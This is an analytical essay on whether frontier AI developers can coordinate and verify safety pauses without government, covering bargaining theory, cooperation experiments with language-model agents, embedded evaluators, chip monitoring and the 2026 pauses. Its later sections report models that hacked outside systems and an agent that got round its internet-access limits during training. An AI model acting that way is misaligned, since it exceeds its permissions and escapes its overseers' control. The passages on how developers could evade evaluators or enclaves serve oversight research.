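Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that even two parties can miss worthwhile deals. When a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it isn't certain that a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal unless an outsider subsidises it. Suppose a delay would cost a developer anything from 0 to 100 and is worth anything from 0 to 100 to the public, with every value equally likely. Under the best possible procedure, they agree only if the delay is worth at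 least 25 more than it costs. They miss 44% of the worthwhile deals but lose only 16% of the possible gain, because the missed deals are the least valuable ones. Faster or cheaper negotiation would not help, because the proof assumes that negotiating is free.

The damage can be far worse with many parties. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied decisions that need everyone's consent. They proved that, under mild conditions, the chance that people agree to an efficient proposal falls to zero as their number grows.

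Suppose a developer would gain 150 from releasing a model early but needs the consent of 100 people. Each person would lose either 0 or 2, with equal chance, and nobody else knows which. The total loss will be close to 100, so the release is almost certainly worthwhile. But a person who would lose nothing can claim to lose 2, since one claim among a hundred hardly affects whether the deal goes ahead. The developer would then have to pay everyone 2, or 200 in all, which is more than it gains. If it offers everyone less, anyone who really would lose 2 refuses, and there is only a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance that no one would lose 2. The same problem arises when the public has to pay a developer to wait, except that people then understate how much they care.

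These proofs rule out perfect bargaining, but bargaining could still be useful. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021) reviewed real environmental bargains of the kind Coase had in mind. They could not tell whether the outcomes were efficient or only better than what came before, but an improvement would be enough to make such bargains worthwhile.

AI agents might also address the problem directly by proving facts that people can only assert. Suppose developers could show their contracts and computing bills to an agent that checks them, reports one number and deletes the rest. Those with the highest costs of delay would prove them to claim more compensation. Everyone would then assume that the remaining developers had lower costs, so those with the next highest would prove theirs too, and so on. In "Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure" (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton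 modelled programs that reveal private information only if the other side has committed to cooperate. They proved that, under certain conditions, such programs can reach fully efficient outcomes without a mediator.

That would improve on human bargaining, but only for facts that records can confirm. Nobody can audit how much a person minds a one-in-a-million risk, and an owner who wants a better deal can lie to her own agent. Companies can also avoid creating inconvenient evidence, since a developer that never runs a dangerous-capability test has no result to disclose. Even complete honesty would not solve the problem in the example with six developers, who knew everything about one another and still stayed away.

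### Clauses, pledges and bonuses

A clause that cancels the deal unless all six developers sign gives each a reason to sign, but only if they believe it will be enforced. Under the clause, a developer gains 5.83 if all six sign and nothing if it refuses. But if five have signed and the sixth refuses, the five can either cancel the deal or drop the clause and build the safeguard for 5 each, which still leaves each of them 5 ahead. If the sixth expects them to drop the clause, it refuses. A clause that requires only three signatures is credible, because two developers wouldn't go ahead alone, but it lets the other three free ride.

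Treaties often take effect without unanimous ratification. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by 55 countries, including enough industrialised countries to account for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It took effect in 2005 without the United States, then the world's largest emitter. Similarly, the city of Hawthorne stayed outside the pumping agreement in California's West Basin.

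How members set the terms also seems to matter. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) reports experiments in which coalitions that required less of their members did not attract more of them. Groups gained substantially when each member proposed a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal bound them all. Developers might accept a modest common standard more readily if it came from the most reluctant signatory rather than the keenest. *Voting on contributions to a threshold public goods game* (Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer, 2014) found that a binding unanimous vote produced significantly higher contributions than leaving each player to decide alone, even though the players did not know exactly how much they needed to raise. But such a vote presupposes that everyone takes part.

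An assurance contract binds only if enough others sign, so nobody has to fear paying for something that never happens. Crowdfunding sites use such contracts, and software could run one among thousands of parties at almost no cost. They work well for the assurance game in the first section. But they add nothing for the six developers, who already paid nothing when too few joined, and whose problem was that each hoped somebody else would sign.

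The economist Alex Tabarrok suggested an improvement in "The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts" (1998). An entrepreneur promises to pay a bonus to everyone who signed if the contract fails. In the six-developer example, it could work like this:

1. The entrepreneur offers to build the safeguard if all six developers sign and pay 5 each. If fewer sign, each signer pays nothing and receives 1.
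2. If the other five sign, a developer gets 5 by signing and nothing by refusing.
3. If fewer than five others sign, it gets 1 by signing and nothing by refusing.
4. Signing is better either way, so all six sign. The entrepreneur collects 30, spends 25 and never pays a bonus.

The bonus removes the stable outcome in which nobody joins, without compelling anybody to join. Experiments suggest it works fairly well with real people. In "Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding" (2021), Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas tested bonuses in laboratory fundraising campaigns. Bonuses could raise the success rate by 50% or more, and giving them only to early contributors worked as well as giving them to all contributors and cost less.

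But the entrepreneur has to know what the safeguard is worth to each developer. A developer that values it at only 4 will refuse, so the contract fails and the entrepreneur owes 5 in bonuses. The offer also has to be final. If the other five developers can collect their bonuses and then build the safeguard by themselves, the sixth does better by refusing, as it did under the unanimity clause. For a safeguard costing billions, somebody would also have to put up large bonuses, most likely a government or a very rich charity.

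Since so much depends on who attends, a small amount of compulsion might make a large difference. Dixit and Olson describe a form of coercion that restores efficiency. Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, found that some ways of assigning property rights let people with private information solve public-good problems voluntarily, while in other cases a procedure can reach the efficient outcome by slightly coercing people into taking part. A law requiring all six developers to attend and accept the majority's decision would be enough, and each would pay 4.17 for a benefit of 10.

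Ellingsen and Paltseva's 2016 paper points to another possibility, joint ownership of an asset, so that no member of the group can act alone. If developers jointly owned the data centre where they all trained their models, a company that left the talks would also lose its computing power. This could start as a private contract, though today's developers have their own data centres and little reason to pool them.

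### AI agents play the same games

The theory assumes that parties consistently pursue their own interests. People often don't, which may be why Hong and Lim's players did better than predicted. Experiments could partly answer whether AI agents would be as generous.

"Cooperate or Collapse" (2024), by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, described an early test called GovSim. Five copies of a language model shared a lake that could hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they decided how much to catch and then talked, and the remaining fish doubled, up to the lake's limit. The group could therefore safely take half of a full lake every month. The fishery collapsed if less than 5 tons remained, and the aim was to keep it going for 12 months. In this and two similar settings, a pasture and a polluted river, most of the 15 models tested ruined the resource, and the best sustained it in less than 54% of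 runs. The agents did better when they could talk, as people had in Ostrom's laboratory, and when they were asked to consider what would happen if everyone did the same.

Better reasoning sometimes makes AI models cooperate less. Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado, in "Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models" (2025), gave models 100 points to keep or put into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while o1, which reasons at length before it answers, contributed 20% of the time. When the models played repeatedly, groups with more reasoning agents earned less. "Corrupted by Reasoning" (2025), by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, reports a similar result in a game where agents could pay to punish free riders. Several ordinary models sustained high cooperation, while the o1 series struggled to do so.

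Both of those OpenAI models date from 2024, but newer models do not seem to be more cooperative. "CoopEval" (2026), by Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues, reports that recent models consistently defected in one-off dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned first. Of the ways to restore cooperation that the study compared, the most effective among capable models were contracts that paid players according to the outcome and mediators that players could let decide for them. Repeated play also helped, but much less when partners kept changing.

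These results are better for advocates of AI tools than they might seem. An agent that contributes 96% of the time regardless of its owner's interests is a poor representative, and a company would soon replace it. A Coasean market needs agents that defect without a contract but keep to the ones they sign. However, a loyal agent that understands contracts can also tell when its owner would do better not to sign one. If human players did better than Dixit and Olson predicted because they were generous or didn't calculate carefully, replacing them with good agents could bring the outcome closer to the prediction.

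### Weaker agents and absent people

Parties with worse agents may still reach a deal, but on worse terms. In the earlier example where 1,000 people could buy a delay from a developer, any price from 50 to 99 left both sides better off. A developer with a much better agent might get 98. The delay would still happen, but the public would pay almost as much as the delay was worth to it, and the developer would get nearly all of the benefit from the deal.

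Some evidence suggests this could happen without the weaker side noticing. In "Project Deal" (2026), Anthropic had Claude agents buy and sell its employees' belongings for them. People represented by the stronger of two models got better deals, and those with the weaker one did not seem to realise they were at a disadvantage. Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues found similar imbalances in simulated consumer purchases in "The Automated but Risky Game" (2025). The stakes in the office marketplace were small, and a public agency could in principle buy everybody the best agent available. But it would have more difficulty matching a frontier developer's computing power or knowledge of its own unreleased model.

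Some people cannot bargain at all. Young children can't instruct an agent, and somebody who has never heard of a model can't say what its release is worth to her. An agent could guess on their behalf, but then whoever designed the agent decides what they want. People in poor countries may be able to instruct an agent but have little to offer. If a developer has the right to release, a person who lives on $3 a day can't pay much to delay it, however much she stands to lose, so her life counts for little in the price.

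Future people would lose the most from a permanent catastrophe, but they can't consent or pay. Someone living has to appoint their representative, choose the instructions and decide how much weight the representative gets. Wales did this with a 2015 law that created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can advise and criticise public bodies but can't overrule them. An AI agent in that job would face the same limits, since it would have no client to correct it and no money to offer. Governments can collect from people who are not yet born by borrowing now and leaving later taxpayers to repay the debt. A private coalition could borrow too, but it can't tax the people who benefit.

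## Whether promises can be checked and enforced without a state

Even if every developer that matters signs an agreement, someone still has to check whether each one keeps its promise and penalize those that don't. A group that can check compliance well may be unable to penalize violations at all.

In the first section's assurance game, checking can be enough without a penalty. Developer A takes care if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that B will. Suppose A starts at 50%, and an outside evaluator passes every careful developer but also passes 40% of careless ones. If B passes, A's estimate rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 71%, so A takes care. If the evaluator passed more than half of careless developers, A's estimate would stay below two-thirds and A would cut corners even if B passed. In the prisoner's dilemma, checking helps only if it leads to a penalty for carelessness.

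### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. He wanted them to check whether a developer follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. The work goes roughly like this:

1. The developer and the evaluators agree on what to examine and what the evaluators may see.
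2. The evaluators move in, usually with company computers and desks.
3. They read internal records, run their own tests and question staff.
4. The developer reads a draft and removes confidential material.
5. The evaluators publish the rest and explain how the removals affect their conclusions.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks using internal data, staff polls and interviews to study whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders could not have worked this out from Anthropic's products, because the models behind the speed-up were unreleased. The finding was also awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive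 was calling for a slowdown and which, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, planned to sell shares to the public that month. Anthropic says the study began before its commitment to embedded evaluators and is separate from it.

Readers have to take much of the result on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators explain that they could share their broadest conclusions freely, but that, to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. A rival deciding whether to slow down must therefore rely on METR's judgement. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic gives some reason to do so. In May, METR wrote that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. In its November *Review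 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Anthropic began giving METR embedded access in October. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as talks went on, according to the Reuters report carried in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI's Sam Altman had also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing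 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms for those two assessors.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| What they examine | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are |
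| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Publication | No veto, but narrow redactions that METR can challenge publicly | Redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions, and nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

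Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. The assessors at OpenAI cannot read the company's internal messages, and Apollo Research may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet. Apollo Research can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was the first task on Amodei's list, and it is the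 check that an agreement between rivals would most need.

Embedded evaluation is therefore in use, but barely. The simplest way for a developer to fool an evaluator is to keep the risky work outside the agreed scope, and negotiating each request gives the developer many chances to do that. The evaluator can limit the damage by publishing what it asked for and didn't get, as Transluce plans to do.

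It also needs the developer's permission throughout, and sometimes its money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. In The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic says the money should eventually come from a common pool or from governments. METR is a better model because it takes no payment from AI companies, but donors may not be willing to fund a team like this at every developer.

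### Chips, power and hardware records

Some checks, such as satellite imaging, don't require access to a developer's facilities. "Verification methods for international AI agreements" (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, distinguishes these from checks that need the suspect's consent and checks that need special rules for hardware.

Training a large model takes a lot of electricity, which is hard to hide. An H100, a training chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, uses about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, so a 100-megawatt data centre could run about 70,000 of them. At 40% of their top speed, they would perform 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in Amodei's June proposal, in about 40 days. An observer who knows a site's power supply can therefore work out the most training it could have done. But the same chips are also used to answer customers' questions,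 and the two uses look much alike from outside.

Power readings are much less useful for catching someone who cheats slowly with few chips. A thousand such chips need only 1.4 megawatts, which would not stand out at a factory. In about six months, they could perform as many operations as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5.

To learn what chips are doing, inspectors need records from the hardware. Yonadav Shavit set out one scheme in "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?" (2023):

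1. Inspectors keep track of who owns every advanced chip.
2. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is working on.
3. The developer keeps a full record of each training run, including its data and settings.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random and compare their snapshots with the record. They can rerun a short stretch of training to confirm that the record is genuine.

Random checks work well on registered chips. If a developer secretly uses 1% of its registered chips for forbidden training, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But these checks can't catch a developer that uses unregistered chips. In "Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority" (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Even the low figure is ten times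 the number a developer would need to cheat if it were willing to train slowly.

Counting chips and estimating power are already possible, but tamper-resistant records of what chips compute are still mostly a research project. "Verifying International Agreements on AI" (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six layers of checks, including security features inside chips, separate devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. The layers are largely independent, so a state that cheated would have to defeat several at once. Baker and colleagues conclude that together the layers could eventually let states verify one another's compliance, but that many of the technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested.

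Satellite monitoring can be done without anyone's permission. Chip makers could share their sales records if their customers agreed, and data-centre owners could admit inspectors under a private contract. Tracking every chip is harder to arrange privately because it has to include people who never signed any agreement.

### An AI inspector that releases only a verdict

Anthropic's redactions show why checking is difficult even when a developer is willing, since the evidence that would convince a rival might also help it. An AI inspector could read the evidence and reveal only its conclusion. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed using AI models as trusted intermediaries of this kind in "Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography" (2025). Developers could use one as follows:

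1. They agree on a question, such as whether a company's latest training run stayed under a limit, and on a model to answer it.
2. They load the model into a secure enclave, a part of a computer that shields its contents from the machine's owner and can prove which software it is running.
3. The company under inspection supplies its records.
4. The model answers yes or no, and the enclave deletes everything else.

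Each yes-or-no answer reveals little, but a rival that could keep asking whether the training run exceeded different limits would soon know almost exactly how large it was. Twenty well-chosen questions are enough to single out one possibility among a million. The agreement would therefore have to fix the questions in advance.

Researchers have built some of the tools needed to check such promises. In "Attestable Audits" (2025), Christoph Schnabl and colleagues ran standard tests on a Llama model inside an enclave, so that neither the model's owner nor the auditor had to show its material to the other. Judging a company's records is much harder than running a fixed test. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they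 handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Better models may fix that, but they can't assess records they never receive. An enclave can prove what the inspector read but not that the company supplied everything, so the easiest way to fool the inspector is to leave something out. Embedded evaluators or hardware records would have to confirm that the files are complete. The enclave is also vulnerable if the inspected company owns the computer. In "TEE.fail" (2025), Jalen Chuang and colleagues extracted secret keys from widely used enclaves using physical access and equipment that cost under $1,000.

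An AI inspector needs the consent of the company it inspects and the trust of everyone who relies on its verdict. That trust may be hard to get, because the most capable inspectors are models made by the companies under inspection. An open-weight model would be easier for all sides to examine, but somewhat less capable.

### Punishment by peers in the laboratory

Even if checks reveal a breach, each party may leave the burden of punishing it to the others. Experiments show that people often pay to punish strangers, although standard theory predicts that nobody will.

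In "Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments" (2000), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put people into groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens a round. Each token put into a common project paid 0.4 to every member, so contributing one cost the giver 0.6 but earned the group 1.6. Participants played ten rounds without punishment and ten in which they could pay to reduce another player's earnings after seeing everyone's contribution.

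| | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Groups reshuffled every round | 19% | 58% |
| Same group throughout | 38% | 85% |

Frontier developers resemble the fixed groups, since the same few companies face one another year after year.

People will also choose to accept penalties once they have seen them work. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach gave 84 people that choice in "The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions" (2006). In each of 30 rounds, players joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions. Punishing cost 1 token and took 3 from the target. At first, only about a third chose the group with sanctions. By the end, more than 90% were in it and contributed nearly everything they had, while contributions in the other group had collapsed.

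This is one of the most encouraging results for voluntary enforcement, but it depends on keeping the benefits of cooperation from outsiders, which AI agreements don't do. Each group's project paid only its own members, so anyone who stayed in the group without sanctions gained nothing from the other group's cooperation. A developer that stays out of a safety agreement still benefits from a lower risk of catastrophe, and may win customers from those who joined.

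People can also punish those who cooperate. For "Antisocial Punishment Across Societies" (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a similar game with 1,120 people in 16 cities. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 18 of the 20 tokens in Boston and 17.7 in Copenhagen down to 6.9 in Riyadh and 5.7 in Athens. In some cities, players often punished people who had contributed *more* than they had, perhaps in revenge for earlier fines or because generous players made them look bad. This was more common where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and similar cheating. A comparison of 16 cities can't establish cause, but the pattern suggests that peer punishment works best alongside a trusted state, and so may be a poor substitute for one.

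A developer could likewise turn on a rival whose caution embarrasses it. If accused, it could retaliate by suing its accuser, poaching staff or making accusations of its own. In "Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games" (2008), Nikos Nikiforakis let punished players punish others in return. People became less willing to punish, and contributions declined over time.

As in Ostrom's experiment, nobody could refuse to pay a fine, so the experimenters did part of a state's job.

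### What a developer could lose

In lab experiments on cooperation, the experimenter collects the fines that participants impose on each other. Without a state, AI developers have no equivalent, so they would have to punish a developer that breaks its promises by withholding something it needs. Suppliers, customers and staff have most of the power to do this, because developers control little of what their rivals need.

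| What a cheat might lose | How much it would hurt | What the penalty depends on |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Badly within a year or two, but installed chips keep running | Contract courts, if the maker has already promised delivery, and export law to stop resale abroad |
| Cloud service | Almost at once, for a developer that rents its computing power | Contract courts, which decide whether the provider may cut off a paying customer |
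| Insurance | Little for a rich company, unless a law or lender requires cover | Contract courts, and any law that makes cover compulsory |
| Customers | Heavily but slowly, once their contracts run out | Mostly their own choice |
| Staff | Severely, if many leave together | Their own choice, within employment law |

Cutting off cloud service is the quickest of these, but it wouldn't affect everyone equally. Google designs its own chips, runs its own data centres and rents computing power to Anthropic, so it could punish Anthropic far more easily than anyone could punish Google. Like chip makers, cloud providers that joined a boycott would also lose sales and could face antitrust problems.

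A contract could let a cloud provider suspend a developer if a named evaluator finds a serious breach. The developer would probably ask a judge to keep the service running during the dispute, so even this private penalty needs a court that upholds it quickly. Across borders, the penalty may also need export law, because a developer that loses one supplier can try to buy through a middleman or rent from a provider in another country.

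Staff have more power than the table may suggest. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days without any court being involved. But the employees used that power to restore their chief executive, not to enforce a safety rule, and many owned shares whose value depended on the company's success. Employees may be reluctant to punish a breach that makes them richer.

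Some industries enforce agreements mostly by themselves. Lisa Bernstein's "Opting Out of the Legal System" (1992) describes how New York's diamond dealers take disputes to their trading club's own arbitrators instead of a court. If a dealer ignores a ruling, the club can suspend him and tell diamond exchanges around the world, which makes it very hard for him to keep trading. This works because dealers constantly need one another's trust to do business. A frontier developer sells mainly to people outside the industry, so if a club of its rivals expelled it, it would suffer some embarrassment and lose some shared security information, but it would lose few sales.

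### Penalties that collect themselves

A group can collect deposits in advance so that it doesn't have to recover money from members who break their promises. Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, does this with the people who validate its transactions, who must each deposit at least 32 ether. If a validator signs two contradictory records, the two signatures prove the offence, and the software takes part of the deposit without anyone having to sue.

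Few breaches of an AI agreement would leave such clear proof. Software can't verify whether a developer ran its safety tests properly, so it would have to act on a report from an evaluator or an AI inspector, and the penalty would be only as reliable as that report. If the forfeited deposit went to rivals, they would gain by making false accusations, so a charity would be a safer recipient.

The deposit must also be large enough to deter a breach. If a developer would gain $2 billion from a breach and has a 50% chance of losing its deposit, the deposit has to exceed $4 billion. A company might accept that, particularly if the money earned interest. But if the breach could bring a lead worth $100 billion, the deposit would have to exceed $200 billion. A developer could also sue to get its money back, and American judges often refuse to uphold contract penalties that are out of proportion to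 the likely harm.

An automatic penalty, whatever its size, can take only assets that the developer has already handed over, and it can't stop a training run. Once the deposit is gone, the penalty no longer gives the developer a reason to comply, although the group can reduce this problem by taking the money in stages. Programs that read each other's code have a similar limit, because they bind only the decisions that people have delegated to them.

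Chips that enforce rules themselves would remove this limit. "Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute" (2025), by James Petrie and colleagues, proposes a tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip that could monitor its use and enforce limits on training. This could in principle halt a forbidden run without courts or police. But it would not cover the chips that developers already own, and developers have little reason to buy hardware that can restrict their work. Someone would also have to decide which rules the chips enforce. If whoever decides could stop any developer's work and no developer could leave, they would have much of the power that opponents of a state want to avoid.

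Private tools can replace much of the expertise a state would bring to checking promises, and some of its access. METR learned things inside Anthropic that few governments could have discovered, but Anthropic had to let it in, and no tool yet gives outsiders a dependable way into a company that refuses. Private tools can replace much less of a state's role in enforcement. They can punish breaches worth less to a developer than its deposit, and customers and staff may punish some others. But deterring a developer that expects to win the race by cheating would still require the threat of losing its chips or computing power, and that threat relies heavily on courts and export controls.

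## What voluntary coordination among AI developers has achieved

Frontier developers have been promising restraint since 2023, and some of them exercised it in 2026. What this shows about coordination depends on how they came to do so. Restraint is unilateral if a developer holds back whatever its rivals do, parallel if several hold back at about the same time without promising one another anything, and joint if they agree to hold back together. Only joint restraint can test whether developers would keep a bargain without a state, because the other two kinds don't involve one.

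### Promises before 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

In July 2023, at the White House's request, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments, which included testing models for dangers before release, sharing information about risks and protecting the weights of unreleased models. None of the companies promised to slow AI development. Eight more companies joined that year, and Apple became the sixteenth in 2024 (The White House, 2024).

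"Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?" (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, turned the eight commitments into a scoring system and applied it to what the 16 companies had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was about 50%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reason to say little about their security, so some that scored zero may still have protected their weights, but outsiders couldn't tell which.

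Sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments for a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more signed later. The twenty include a few Chinese developers. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. This is the closest that developers in several countries have come to a common promise to stop, although each company chose its own level.

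"Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks" (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues, graded the 12 frameworks that companies had published by then. It used 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices already in the 12 frameworks could have scored 52%, which is 17 percentage points above the highest score. This gap suggests that Amodei's race to the top is slow. The scores measure the quality of the written policies, not whether companies followed them.

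Developers also have an organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum supports independent safety research and runs a voluntary information-sharing arrangement, though very few details of the arrangement are public. It has no publicly known power to inspect a member, delay a member's model or punish a broken promise. In that respect it is closer to the chemical makers' Responsible Care programme than to the nuclear operators' INPO.

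In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published what they found. This was real cooperation between rivals, but neither company had to delay a product, so it is weak evidence of what they would do if cooperation hurt their business.

### Anthropic's changed pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. The Next Web instead describes the change as weakening a safety pledge to keep pace with competitors.

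The two descriptions are compatible. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, a developer that took care alone lost 1 unit while its rival gained 3. Anthropic was declining to be that developer. But every developer can use Anthropic's argument. Felstead points out that each may believe it is more careful than the others and so conclude that it should keep going.

In June, Anthropic instead said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to decide what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Such an offer could help if developers are in an assurance game. The day before Anthropic's offer, OpenAI had argued in a report quoted by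 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "democratic governments", not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules.

### The pauses of 2026

In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They were describing a collective-action problem that they wanted a state to help solve.

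Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work that summer, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities. For several weeks it also stopped the riskier parts of the models' reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's reinforcement learning and a longer hold on its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

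In September, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's promise to pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. Later that month, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

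| When | Developer | What it held back | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the learning | Break-ins by its own models |
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the run | The attack on Hugging Face |
| September | OpenAI | Work with tools on its most capable models | Until it had better safeguards | An agent that evaded internet limits |
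| September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given | Unauthorised behaviour by the model |
| November | Anthropic | The main training run of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to the company |

The summer pauses were at most parallel rather than coordinated. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as the second of the leading labs to reveal a pause. Each company had its own problem to fix, and neither said its pause depended on the other's.

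Other developers kept releasing models. Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model, on 10 August (Hindustan Times, *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*, 2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, also known as xAI, released Grok 4.6 two days later (9to5Mac, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, 2026). The Chinese developer DeepSeek followed on 21 August with an experimental model (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8*, 2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model, on 30 September (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026), but restricted access at first.

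The companies that had paused released models too. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after lifting the hold on its largest run, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Developers prepare such releases for months, so these launches don't prove that anyone took advantage of a rival's pause, but customers would have had trouble noticing that the industry had slowed.

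### Amodei's plan and the White House accord

On 12 September, between those two launches, Amodei called for the industry to pace itself. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators access to its work.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

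Amodei argued that this would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of that time. He now thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to work on alignment.

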